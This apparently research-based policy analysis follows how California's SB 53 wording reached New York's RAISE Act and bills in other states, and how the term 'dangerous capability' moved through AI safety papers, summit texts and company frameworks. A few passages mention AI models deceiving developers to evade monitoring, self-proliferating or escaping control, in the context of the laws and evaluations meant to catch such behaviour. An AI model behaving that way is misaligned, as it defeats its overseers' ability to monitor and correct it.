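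Hochul and the sponsors agreed to use California's text as the base and restore a few of the sponsors' provisions, and she signed the original bill on 19 December. The bill that carried out the agreement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), followed on 8 January. Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

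New York has therefore enacted two RAISE Acts. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) labels the June text "Enacted 2025-12-19". Hochul did sign that text on that date, but the March law repealed it. Anyone who compared this copy with SB 53 would conclude that New York had written its own rules.

### The three texts compared

| Provision | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, March 2026 | What happened |
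|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Copied |
| Safety document | A "safety and security protocol" on protections, cybersecurity and testing | A "frontier AI framework" on ten topics | The same ten topics, described "in detail" | Copied, slightly tightened |
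| Harm to prevent | "Critical harm": at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | "Catastrophic risk": a risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same as SB 53 | Copied |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours, with SB 53's definition of an incident | Deadline survived, definition copied |
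| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | No ban | Dropped |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Cut |

The requirement to publish a framework is a convenient passage for measuring the overlap. In SB 53 it has 242 words: 43 in the opening and 199 in the ten topics, counting each hyphenated word as two and ignoring the list numbers. New York's March text has 239 of them in the same order. The other three are "approaches", which became "handles", and two cross-references. The share of SB 53's passage that New York kept is therefore

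239 / 242 ≈ 98.8%

The June act shares no five-word sequence with the passage. The March law also repeats all twelve of SB 53's definitions in the same order, changing little except number formats and a cross-reference, and adds four of its own.

Some of the copied text fits New York less well than California. New York's legislature declares that AI could bring advances in "medicine, wildfire forecasting and prevention, and climate modeling"; California's version says "climate science" instead of "climate modeling". New York's findings also include the phrase "robust and transparent evidence environment", which SB 53 took from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. New York left out the sentence crediting the report's working group, so citation tracing would miss this connection, which text matching would find.

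But some of the shared wording predates the redline. The June act and SB 53 already had nearly the same definition of a model weight, and both called for "a short and plain statement" from developers about each incident. Both bills drew on California's vetoed SB 1047, which probably explains these matches.

The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline and the rule that the 72 hours begin once a developer has facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. They also kept an exemption for university research and a clause limiting the law to models developed, deployed or operating in New York. New provisions in the March law require large developers to file a statement about their ownership and pay fees toward a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can write its own rules, a power that Cooley notes SB 53 does not give California's agency.

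Some accounts credit the governor with changes she did not make. Cooley says the amendments removed an audit requirement and a whistleblower section, but the text she signed in December had neither. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, write that she softened liability by letting companies point to the role of third parties. The June text already let a developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible.

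### More shared text, weaker duties

The copied sentences added duties in California, which had no law of this kind before SB 53, but many of them replaced stricter provisions in New York. The largest loss was the ban on releasing dangerous models. The March law requires developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments, but they can still release a model that fails its tests, as Lapowsky pointed out about the governor's draft.

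Because the threshold switched from spending to revenue, a startup that has spent $200 million on training but earns little has only the lighter duties that the March law applies to every frontier developer. Under the June act, it would have had all the duties. The March law also dropped the June act's coverage of some smaller models that developers train on the output of a frontier model, a technique called knowledge distillation. The sponsors' side had wanted to cover these models partly because the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly used the technique, and one of Lapowsky's sources said of the change, "They just let China off the hook."

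Even the 72-hour deadline, probably the sponsors' clearest win, now applies to fewer incidents. Under the June act, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights before anyone was harmed, if the theft was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the March law, the developer must report a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, or if a catastrophic risk leads to some other harm. The March law still covers one kind of incident before anyone is hurt, when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows greatly increased risk.

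Some of California's text was more demanding than the June text it replaced. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the June act's safety protocol as less prescriptive about governance and mitigation than California's framework. California's text also requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new model, which the June act didn't. In her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield quote, Hochul objected that the June version would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That criticism seems fair for the protocol, but it is a poor explanation for cutting the maximum penalties by 90%.

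How much the sponsors lost depends on what would have happened otherwise. MultiState reports that Hochul had threatened to veto the bill if they refused. The March law is a gain for them compared with a veto, and Gounardes called it "the strongest law in the country" in City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). It is still mostly a loss compared with the bill they passed. The 98.8% figure is the same whichever comparison is used, so anyone using text reuse to measure an advocate's success needs to record what each copied clause replaced, which could be a stricter rule, a weaker one or nothing at all.

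### Who wanted the same rules in both states

The redline came from Hochul, but Axios reported that AI companies and startups had already been pressing for major changes to the RAISE Act and suggesting that it follow SB 53 more closely. In the same week as the redline, Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, began running ads against Bores, a candidate for Congress.

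One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the group had scared Hochul. Her spokesperson said that campaign donations don't affect government decisions. Bores, on the other side, had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Lapowsky's sources also said that the redline went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had wanted, and that Tech:NYC preferred some of the RAISE Act's language. The reporting is good evidence that companies lobbied for California's wording, but it doesn't establish that Hochul chose it because of them.

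Hochul herself argued for uniformity. In Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), she said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. Industry lobbyists argued that matching state laws would give companies certainty. This argument has some merit, because the same few companies are subject to both laws, and writing two different safety documents about one model costs money without obviously making anyone safer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the required frameworks and transparency reports identical in the two states, so one set of documents should largely satisfy both laws.

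Critics reply that an identical law adds little. Large developers already had to comply with SB 53, so copying it mainly lets New York's attorney general punish violations too. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that a law which "was always meant to be a floor" would become the ceiling.

Matching text may not keep the rules uniform, because New York's new office can add reporting requirements without the legislature amending the law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still described an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws after Illinois passed a similar law.

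### The bills that followed

Massachusetts lawmakers copied SB 53 before Hochul did. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), bill S.2630, was filed on 8 October 2025, nine days after California's governor signed SB 53. It keeps the California act's title and lettered definitions, and renames CalCompute, the public computing cluster, "MassCompute". The lettering starts again at (a) in the middle of Section 2, apparently because someone removed California's section number there without replacing it. As in New York, the copied text seems to have replaced a bill that had its own wording. What appears to be the earlier version has different definitions, beginning with "advanced persistent threat", a term for a sophisticated attacker.

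Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, call the spread of California's approach a "Sacramento effect". They found bills on the catastrophic risks of AI models in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Some are near-copies of SB 53, and others add duties or start from another text:

| Bill | Text it mainly follows | What it adds |
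|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts S.2630 | SB 53, nearly word for word | A state fund for AI companies and research |
| Illinois HB 4799 and SB 3312 | SB 53, judging by their official summaries | Little beyond local changes, such as "ILCompute" |
| Illinois SB 3261 | SB 53, including its findings | Child protection plans and a third-party auditor |
| Michigan HB 4668 | The original RAISE Act | A third-party auditor |
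| Illinois SB 315, enacted in July 2026 | SB 53, with parts of New York's March law | Annual independent audits |
| Massachusetts House amendment 166 | SB 53 | Audits, regular risk reports and outside evaluations of models |

The bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah also add duties to protect children. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan count the freedom of information exemptions in HB 4799 and SB 3312 as additions, but SB 53 has a similar exemption from California's public records law.

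A search for SB 53's wording could easily rank Michigan's bill too low, because the bill is closer to the RAISE Act that New York repealed. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, also defines "critical harm" with the June act's figures of 100 people and $1 billion.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Lawmakers had put its text into an existing bill by replacing everything after the enacting clause, so the bill's introduction date doesn't show when the wording was written. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California, New York and Illinois as using "the same core regulatory template". Small differences in wording indicate which state's version the Illinois drafters used for each part.

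The framework passage in the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has 240 of the 242 words in SB 53's version, or 99.2%. It keeps California's "approaches" instead of New York's "handles". It also has a sentence encouraging developers to go beyond the required disclosures, which New York left out. This wording almost certainly came from California's text, perhaps through one of the earlier Illinois bills. The 72-hour deadline and the ownership statement follow New York.

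SB 315's audit clause may come from RAISE Act wording that New York later dropped. The clause requires a developer to keep the audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". The June RAISE Act used the same formula for safety protocols, but neither SB 53 nor New York's March law has it. The first version of the RAISE Act required audits, so it is the obvious text to compare next, along with SB 1047.

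Advocates also link the states. According to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Scott Wisor of Secure AI was one of the advocates who helped shape the Illinois bill, and the Secure AI Project had co-sponsored California's SB 53.

SB 53, in the copy archived by AGORA, already requires anonymous internal reporting, with monthly updates and quarterly summaries, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists all three among the ways Illinois went beyond California. The audits do go beyond California's law, which is some evidence against the fear that it would become a ceiling. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, and OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators that the three states could lead "in advancing aligned frameworks". TechNet, an industry coalition, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without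 national standards.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, which Representative Cusack proposed, has an audit clause that matches the one in SB 315 almost word for word. One clause was probably copied from the other, or both came from the same draft, and the filing dates would help show which. The amendment also changes the definition of a large developer to a company with $500 million in revenue from AI or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development. The spending test would bring back some of the companies that New York's switch to revenue left out.

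## "Dangerous capability" in summit declarations and company safety policies

The frontier AI laws of New York and Illinois repeat hundreds of words from California's, so there is little doubt that California's law was their main source. "Dangerous capability" is harder to trace, partly because both words are common and partly because some of the people who put the phrase into research papers also advised governments or worked at AI companies. The idea also spread further than the phrase, and by 2026 leading developers mostly used other names for it.

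### The 2023 papers and the first company policy

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) proposed testing AI models for "dangerous capabilities". It listed nine, including cyber-offense, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", the ability to break out of a local environment and sustain itself elsewhere. It also advised developers to write internal policies for responding to the results. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used the phrase in its definition of frontier AI.

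The phrase is older than either paper. Shevlane and colleagues thank the participants of a February 2023 workshop on "dangerous capabilities evaluations", so the phrase was in use at least three months before their paper appeared.

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind on 19 September 2023. The policy's summary table has a column headed "Dangerous Capabilities" next to the safeguards required at each capability level (Anthropic 2023). The company promised to pause training or delay releases if its models' capabilities got ahead of its safeguards.

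A week later, the nonprofit ARC Evals, now called METR, explained the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which offered sample language for each part of such a policy, much as a model bill does for a law. Anthropic's acknowledgments suggest that it drew on ARC Evals' work, although from the publication dates alone, METR could have copied Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that its commitments followed the spirit of a framework "being developed by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals", and its announcement credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that "inspired our approach".

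METR also revised its page on 26 October 2023. Among other edits, it changed the paragraph explaining that these policies are not a substitute for regulation, after readers worried that it meant the opposite. The original version, which METR kept online, is the right source for how that paragraph stated METR's position in September.

The May paper and Anthropic's policy also share a dollar figure, which is slightly better evidence of a link between them than the phrase is. Shevlane and colleagues described extreme risks as damage on the scale of tens of thousands of lives or "hundreds of billions of dollars". Anthropic defined a catastrophe as "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Jack Clark of Anthropic co-authored the paper, so the figure could easily have reached the policy through him. But the figures are round and the death tolls differ, so the two groups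 could have arrived at them separately.

### What governments wrote at Bletchley and Seoul

British officials took up the idea of responsible scaling quickly. METR's page already mentions a press release from a California state senator and a speech by Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, whose department published guidance on "responsible capability scaling" in October 2023. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues compared Anthropic's policy with this guidance and call the policy the original example of its kind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was "heartened" that the British government had advocated the practice.

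The UK government had also encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies before the AI summit at Bletchley Park that November, according to its written statement to Parliament. Anthropic had cited "emerging government policy proposals" as one inspiration for its policy. The borrowing probably went both ways within a few weeks, and published texts alone aren't enough to establish the order.

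*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to, doesn't contain the phrase "dangerous capabilities". The governments instead encouraged developers to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". The declaration's concerns about biotechnology, disinformation, cybersecurity and "issues of control" still match the July paper's four examples of dangerous capabilities, but these topics are so common that the overlap is weak evidence of borrowing. Earlier drafts would show whether "dangerous" was ever in the text.

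Six months later, at the next summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024). They promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds at which "severe risks" would be "deemed intolerable". The commitments also don't use the exact phrase. According to the UK Government, 27 nations agreed in a separate statement to work on identifying when model capabilities could pose "severe risks".

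Text matching would link the Seoul commitments to two earlier documents. The Seoul definition of frontier AI repeats parts of the Bletchley Declaration, such as "match or exceed the capabilities present in", but drops Bletchley's mention of harmful narrow AI. The Seoul list of existing good practices comes largely from the White House commitments of July 2023. Both texts share a 14-word clause about investing in cybersecurity to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights".

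METR's 2023 page probably influenced the Seoul commitments, but text matching would not show this because the wording differs. The page recommended that a policy cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability, and all five have counterparts in the commitments. The companies had also seen the same structure in Anthropic's policy, so METR's page was not necessarily the direct source.

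### The companies' own terms

Google DeepMind (2024) published its first framework four days before the Seoul commitments and called its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". The term is still central to version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) wrote of "catastrophic risks". Version 2 of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses the terms "frontier capabilities" and "severe harm" and has two thresholds, High and Critical. Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face breach, so its terms may change again.

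Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, no longer uses the exact phrase "dangerous capabilities", though "dangerous AI capabilities" appears once, in a passage on choosing outside reviewers. The table column called "Dangerous Capabilities" in 2023 is now "Capability or usage threshold". The policy still covers help with biological weapons, so searching for the old phrase would give the false impression that the company had stopped addressing the subject.

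| Date | Text | Key wording | Type of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues | "whether a model has certain dangerous capabilities" | Exact phrase |
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues | "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety" | Exact phrase |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | "A set of dangerous capabilities we think could arise in near-future models" | Exact phrase |
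| 26 September 2023, revised in October | METR | "ahead of whatever dangerous capabilities AI systems have" | Exact phrase |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "potentially harmful capabilities" | Close variant |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI, beta version | "catastrophic risks posed by increasingly powerful models" | Risk term |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | "Critical Capability Levels" | Capability threshold |
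| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | "thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" | Risk threshold |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | "frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm" | Capability and risk terms |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | "capability levels at which frontier AI models may pose significant or severe risks" | Capability threshold |
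| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | "dangerous AI capabilities and propensities" | Close variant |

Capability thresholds and risk thresholds are different rules, so a trace should not count them as synonyms. Suppose a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, but its developer reliably blocks such requests. The model has reached a capability threshold, which is set without counting safeguards. Google, for example, defines its levels by the risk "absent mitigation measures". The model may still be below a risk threshold, which takes safeguards into account. The Seoul commitments let companies use either kind.

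METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies by content, which avoids the problem of their different vocabularies. The policies share components such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and safeguards on deployment. This comparison is more informative than counting phrases, but METR is measuring the spread of its own idea. In the March 2025 edition, METR says it introduced the concept in 2023, and the components it looks for resemble those it recommended then. Anthropic's acknowledgments support METR's claim about the concept's origins, at least for Anthropic's own policy.

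### Reading the author lists

A company wrote the Workday template and legislators received it. Writers and recipients are less separate here. The May 2023 paper had 21 authors, of whom ten worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. If a sentence from the paper appeared in Google's framework, calling it an advocate's wording that had reached a company would be misleading, because Google's own staff might have written it in both documents.

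A table of people and documents makes such connections visible:

| Person | May 2023 paper | July 2023 paper | Other links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Author, Alignment Research Center | None listed | METR credits him with much of the design of responsible scaling policies; Anthropic consulted him on its tests |
| Jack Clark | Author, Anthropic | Thanked | Co-founder of Anthropic |
| Jade Leung | Author, OpenAI; co-organized the February workshop | Author, OpenAI | Later joined the UK's AI Safety Institute |
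| Yoshua Bengio | Author, University of Montreal and Mila | None listed | Led the "State of the Science" report that the UK announced around the Bletchley summit |
| Holden Karnofsky | None listed | Thanked | METR thanked him for help with framing and language |

Seven people are authors of both papers, so the papers don't count as two independent uses of the phrase. The overlap also provides several routes by which wording could have reached companies and governments, but it doesn't show who wrote a given sentence or which document it was copied from. Anderljung and colleagues state that authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim, or any endorsement by an author's employer. It would therefore be wrong to attribute a proposal to OpenAI because its employees were among the authors.

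Affiliations also need dates, because people change jobs. Leung's later work for the British government can't explain a document written before she joined. Acknowledgments can be more specific than author lists. METR thanked Christiano for "intellectual content and design", but Karnofsky and Chris Painter for "framing and language". A researcher would therefore want to interview Karnofsky and Painter about the phrase, and start with Christiano when tracing the idea.

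Summit texts have no author lists. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the companies that met governments at Bletchley on 2 November, which is evidence that they had access to governments but not that they helped draft the summit texts. It can even be unclear whether a text's author is a government or a company. The British government published the Seoul commitments as guidance, while AGORA catalogs them as a proposal by a private-sector company.

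### From company frameworks to SB 53 and back

METR hoped in 2023 that voluntary policies would be a "testbed" for later regulation. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, company frameworks did become a foundation for regulation, including in California.

SB 53's wording fits this account. SB 1047 called the document that developers would have to write a "safety and security protocol". SB 53 calls it a "frontier AI framework", which is closer to Google's "Frontier Safety Framework" and the "safety framework" of the Seoul commitments. SB 53 also allows "multiple-tiered thresholds", which fairly describes what Anthropic and OpenAI already had. These similarities, together with the law's mention of voluntary frameworks, make it very likely that company practice shaped the provision. However, the companies didn't necessarily want the provision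 to be mandatory, and SB 1047 had proposed a similar duty in 2024.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the two companies below responded differently:

| Subject | Before the law took effect | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's description of its policy | May 2025: "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | July 2026: "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks" |
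| Where Anthropic addresses SB 53 | The duty was not yet in force | In a separate compliance framework |
| Google's stated aim | September 2025: to address severe risks from "high-impact capabilities" | April 2026: the same |
| Google's account of governance | No separate section | A short section on responsibilities and escalation |

Anthropic's earlier wording comes from version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. In a post about the framework, Anthropic wrote that much of it "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years". So text that began in a voluntary policy may now be in a legally required document, which a comparison of only the two versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy would miss.

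The policy itself has moved away from the statute's language. In a footnote, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, which includes existential threats, and addresses SB 53's definition elsewhere. The law's damage threshold is $1 billion, at most a hundredth of the figure in Anthropic's 2023 policy, so a document about only the larger disasters could leave out risks that the law covers.

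Anthropic (2026) justifies the weaker commitment by arguing that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers to set the pace. The timing alone might suggest that SB 53 was the reason, since the company announced the rewrite on 24 February, less than two months after the law took effect. METR had anticipated Anthropic's argument in 2023. It suggested that a developer might sometimes continue because of its rivals, provided that it had pressed hard for regulation and openly admitted that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's current policy has milder versions of both conditions. If the company relies on such an argument when industry-wide risk is high, it will report its advocacy efforts and acknowledge when it considers its models a significant risk.

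Google kept a single document. Its 2026 update added the governance section, a glossary and a clearer procedure for deciding when a new version of a model needs another assessment, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI team member. Comparing only the openings would miss these changes, because the first three sentences of the overview repeat the 62 words used in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, and add only the word "Google's".

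SB 53 requires a framework to cover internal governance and substantial changes to models, so it may have prompted some of these additions. The EU's rules could also explain them. "High-impact capabilities" is almost the AI Act's term, and Google was using it a week before California enacted SB 53. Google DeepMind (2025) also described "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" in its account of the September version, a step that the EU's Code of Practice calls for. Because the two laws have similar requirements, a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

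A footnote in the 2026 version also cites UK guidance, METR, OpenAI and two Anthropic pages, including the post about complying with SB 53. Google couldn't have cited that post in September because the law didn't exist yet. The footnote shows that Google's staff knew how Anthropic was responding to the law, so some statutory language could have reached Google's framework through Anthropic's.

### Adopting a term without adopting the duty

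A company can adopt a safety policy's vocabulary without accepting the obligation that originally came with it. One example is METR's term "autonomous replication and adaptation", which is distinctive enough to trace easily. It refers to a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems. METR suggested that developers take "decisive action" if this ability appeared before they had adequate protections.

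Anthropic's changelog shows that in October 2024 the company replaced a threshold for this ability that triggered stronger safeguards with a checkpoint that prompts more testing. It said the level of ability it had first considered didn't warrant those safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 update lists the same term among areas for which the company was still developing threat models and tests. Both companies used METR's term without the duty METR had originally attached to it.

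To compare duties, a researcher can record what triggers each one, what the developer must then do, and what happens if it doesn't:

| Text | Trigger | Required response | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | None | None; governments only encourage transparency | None |
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Capabilities get ahead of safeguards | Pause training or delay release | No legal penalty in the policy |
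| Seoul commitments | Safeguards can't keep risks below the company's thresholds | Do not develop or deploy the model | No legal penalty in the commitments |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | A highly capable model, if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its competitors have strong safeguards | Delay until its own safety case or safeguards are strong enough | No legal penalty in the policy |
| SB 53 | Thresholds that the company chooses | Follow the published framework | Up to $1 million per violation |

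None of the passages behind the last four rows depends on the words "dangerous capability". Only SB 53 has a legal penalty, but it lets companies set the thresholds. A developer with vague thresholds could therefore comply more easily than one with precise ones.

Companies also don't always carry out the duties they agree to. The Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had agreed to publish a framework but had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Two of the six, 01.AI and MiniMax, were not among the original sixteen signatories, so whether they were late depends on when they joined. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on devices.

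OpenAI's term "Critical" does come with a duty. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged that the model had met it and chose the safeguards, so outsiders need evidence about those safeguards, as well as the framework's text, to tell whether the company fulfilled its duty.

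## Other explanations for shared or missing wording

Suppose a think tank says it influenced a state's AI law because one clause repeats a sentence from its paper. That claim depends on six premises, and each needs its own evidence:

| Premise | Evidence needed | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The two texts share wording | Both texts, in the right versions | Connecticut's SB 2 counts as a match under one rule and not under another |
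| The wording is not boilerplate | A search of older and unrelated documents | New York's S5641-A takes its definition of AI from a federal law, which other bills also use |
| The source came first | The earliest date of the passage in each text, including drafts | ALEC's model AI act came after the Utah bill it matches |
| The drafter had the source | An email, a meeting record, a citation or the drafter's own account | Workday denies lobbying on AI governance in Illinois and Rhode Island |
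| The drafter took the words from it | Successive drafts, or a detail that no other possible source contains | Washington State's sponsor could have copied the "controlling factor" clause from California |
| The law would otherwise have differed | The drafter's earlier plans, rival proposals, or a comparison with similar laws | SB 1047 already had a way to update its definitions, so SB 53 might have had one without the governor's report |

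Comparing texts can establish the first premise and helps with the second and fifth. The other premises depend mostly on dates, records and what people say. Wilkerson and colleagues wrote that it is "impossible to prove that another bill was the inspiration" for an idea in the 2010 health care law, and they are right if proof means certainty.

Small doubts about each premise also add up to considerable doubt about the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six premises has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all six are true is then 0.9^6, or about 53%.

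### A third document, or the same drafting office

Two texts can match because both copied a third. In *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, Jansa and Garrett (2015) compared state "Stand Your Ground" laws with each other and with ALEC's model bill. They linked each law to the text it most resembled, and ALEC's model was at the center of the resulting network. Oklahoma's law, for example, had a cosine similarity of 0.948 with the model. But ALEC had based its model on Florida's law, so a state that copied Florida would also score highly against ALEC. A difference of a few words could change which of the two the state seemed to have followed.

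Researchers can test for a common source by finding places where the possible sources differ and checking which version the target has. A shared mistake is the best evidence, because two drafters are unlikely to make the same odd mistake separately. For example, the July text of the federal FRONTIER Act misprints its compute threshold as "10 × 26". If a later bill repeats this, its drafter almost certainly worked from that text or from a draft with the same error.

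Shared wording can also come from the legislature's own drafting office, a source that is easy to overlook. The US House's Office of Legislative Counsel has 78 attorneys, according to Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*. John McCullough, who runs South Dakota's drafting office, said that a central drafting agency should try to keep the law consistent, as reported by Hult (2026), in *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern*. Two sponsors who have never discussed their bills could therefore get the same sentence from one lawyer. If the sentence also appears in the office's bills on unrelated subjects, the office is probably its source.

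### The advocate may have copied the law

A similarity score doesn't show which document borrowed from the other, because it is the same in both directions. Memon and colleagues counted the five-, eight- and ten-word sequences shared by state guidance documents on AI in schools, and noted that the counts don't imply a direction of influence.

Wilkerson and colleagues warned that shared wording could have been copied from a law rather than into it, because most laws are published as bills months or years before they pass. The health care law was an easier case than most because its bill was about mortgages until the Senate replaced the text. For ordinary laws, they suggested identifying what changed after the bill was introduced, then checking whether other bills already contained those changes. For SB 53, this would mean setting aside the whistleblower protections, which were in the bill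 early on, and tracing only what lawmakers added later.

Some matching texts come from partners, so it makes little sense to ask which of them copied the other. Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Carolyn Maloney, for example, worked together on break time for nursing mothers and sponsored identical bills.

An idea can also be much older than the earliest text a search finds. For the health care law's rules on nursing homes, the earliest match was a bill by Senator Charles Grassley from the same Congress. Grassley had worked on the issue since chairing a Senate committee on aging from 1997 to 2000. A similar proposal published by an advocate in 2005 would predate the bill, even though Grassley was already interested in the subject by then.

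### When a drafter asks an ally for the words

Lawmakers often decide what they want before anyone sends them text. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argued that most direct lobbying is help for legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. Legislators care about more issues than they have the time and staff to work on. A lobbyist specializes in a few and can supply research, political intelligence and labor, including material for bills and amendments.

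In their model, a legislator divides a limited amount of effort between one issue and all the others. A lobbyist's help lets the legislator get more done without making the legislator care more about the issue. If the lobbyist provides material for a speech that the legislator was going to give anyway, the legislator may spend most of the saved time on other priorities. Usually, though, using the help takes some of the legislator's staff time, for instance to work out the details of an amendment, so effort shifts toward the lobbyist's issue.

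The theory explains why groups mostly lobby their allies, which would be odd if they mainly aimed to change minds. Hall and Deardorff accepted that lobbyists sometimes change minds, but thought the conditions for it were relatively uncommon.

Matching text alone doesn't show whether a law depended on an advocacy group's draft. Suppose a senator has already decided to require AI developers to report safety incidents. Writing the bill would take the senator's staff 40 hours, and they have 15. An advocacy group sends a draft that they can adapt in 10, and the law ends up repeating its wording. The group didn't give the senator the idea, but without its draft there would have been no bill that year. If the staff had 50 hours to spare and used the draft anyway, the match would be the same, but without the draft they would probably have written a law with different words and much the same duty.

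So it helps to date the decision to legislate separately from the wording. For example, the sponsor of California's AB 331 had publicly committed to the subject two months before the "controlling factor" clause appeared in the bill. Early press releases and notes from staff meetings can show whether the same was true of other bills. Staff can also say how they would have written the bill without help, although they may not want to admit they needed it.

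### Advocates who propose what they expect to pass

Lobbyists tend to know what is about to happen. According to Hall and Deardorff, they provide vote counts and advice on how other players will react. A group that hears about a planned clause can recommend it in a paper a month before the bill appears, and the dates will look like evidence of influence. The group need not be trying to mislead anyone, since it makes sense to spend a small budget on proposals that have a chance.

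A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of influence. If a group makes ten requests that each had an 80% chance of passing anyway, it can expect eight successes without influencing anything. Requests that looked unlikely to succeed when the group made them are more informative, as are those it made before any lawmaker had taken up the subject. Researchers can also check whether the group changed its own position shortly before the bill changed, which would suggest that the group was following the negotiations.

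### Another group with a similar draft

Companies besides Workday offered to help states write AI laws. The Record reported that Microsoft had offered guidance in some states, and that executives from Microsoft and Salesforce testified at the same Washington State hearing as a Workday lobbyist. If Workday had not been involved, one of the other companies might have supplied a definition with the same effect.

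To test this, a researcher needs the other groups' proposals from the same months. The advocacy group's influence on the clause is the difference between the version that passed and the version that would most likely have passed without the group. If that version would have differed only in giving developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, the group can take credit for the 72-hour deadline but not for the reporting duty.

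This comparison can miss the influence of two groups that push for the same clause. If either would have supplied the clause without the other, the law would read the same if one of them had been absent, so by this comparison neither had any influence. But the clause might not exist if both had been absent. A foundation that funds both groups should evaluate them together.

### Adoption for show

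Lawmakers and companies sometimes use an advocate's words mainly because they sound good. The advocate has then changed the text without changing what anyone has to do. The sentence that SB 53's findings repeat from the governor's report is at least partly an example, since it imposes no duty.

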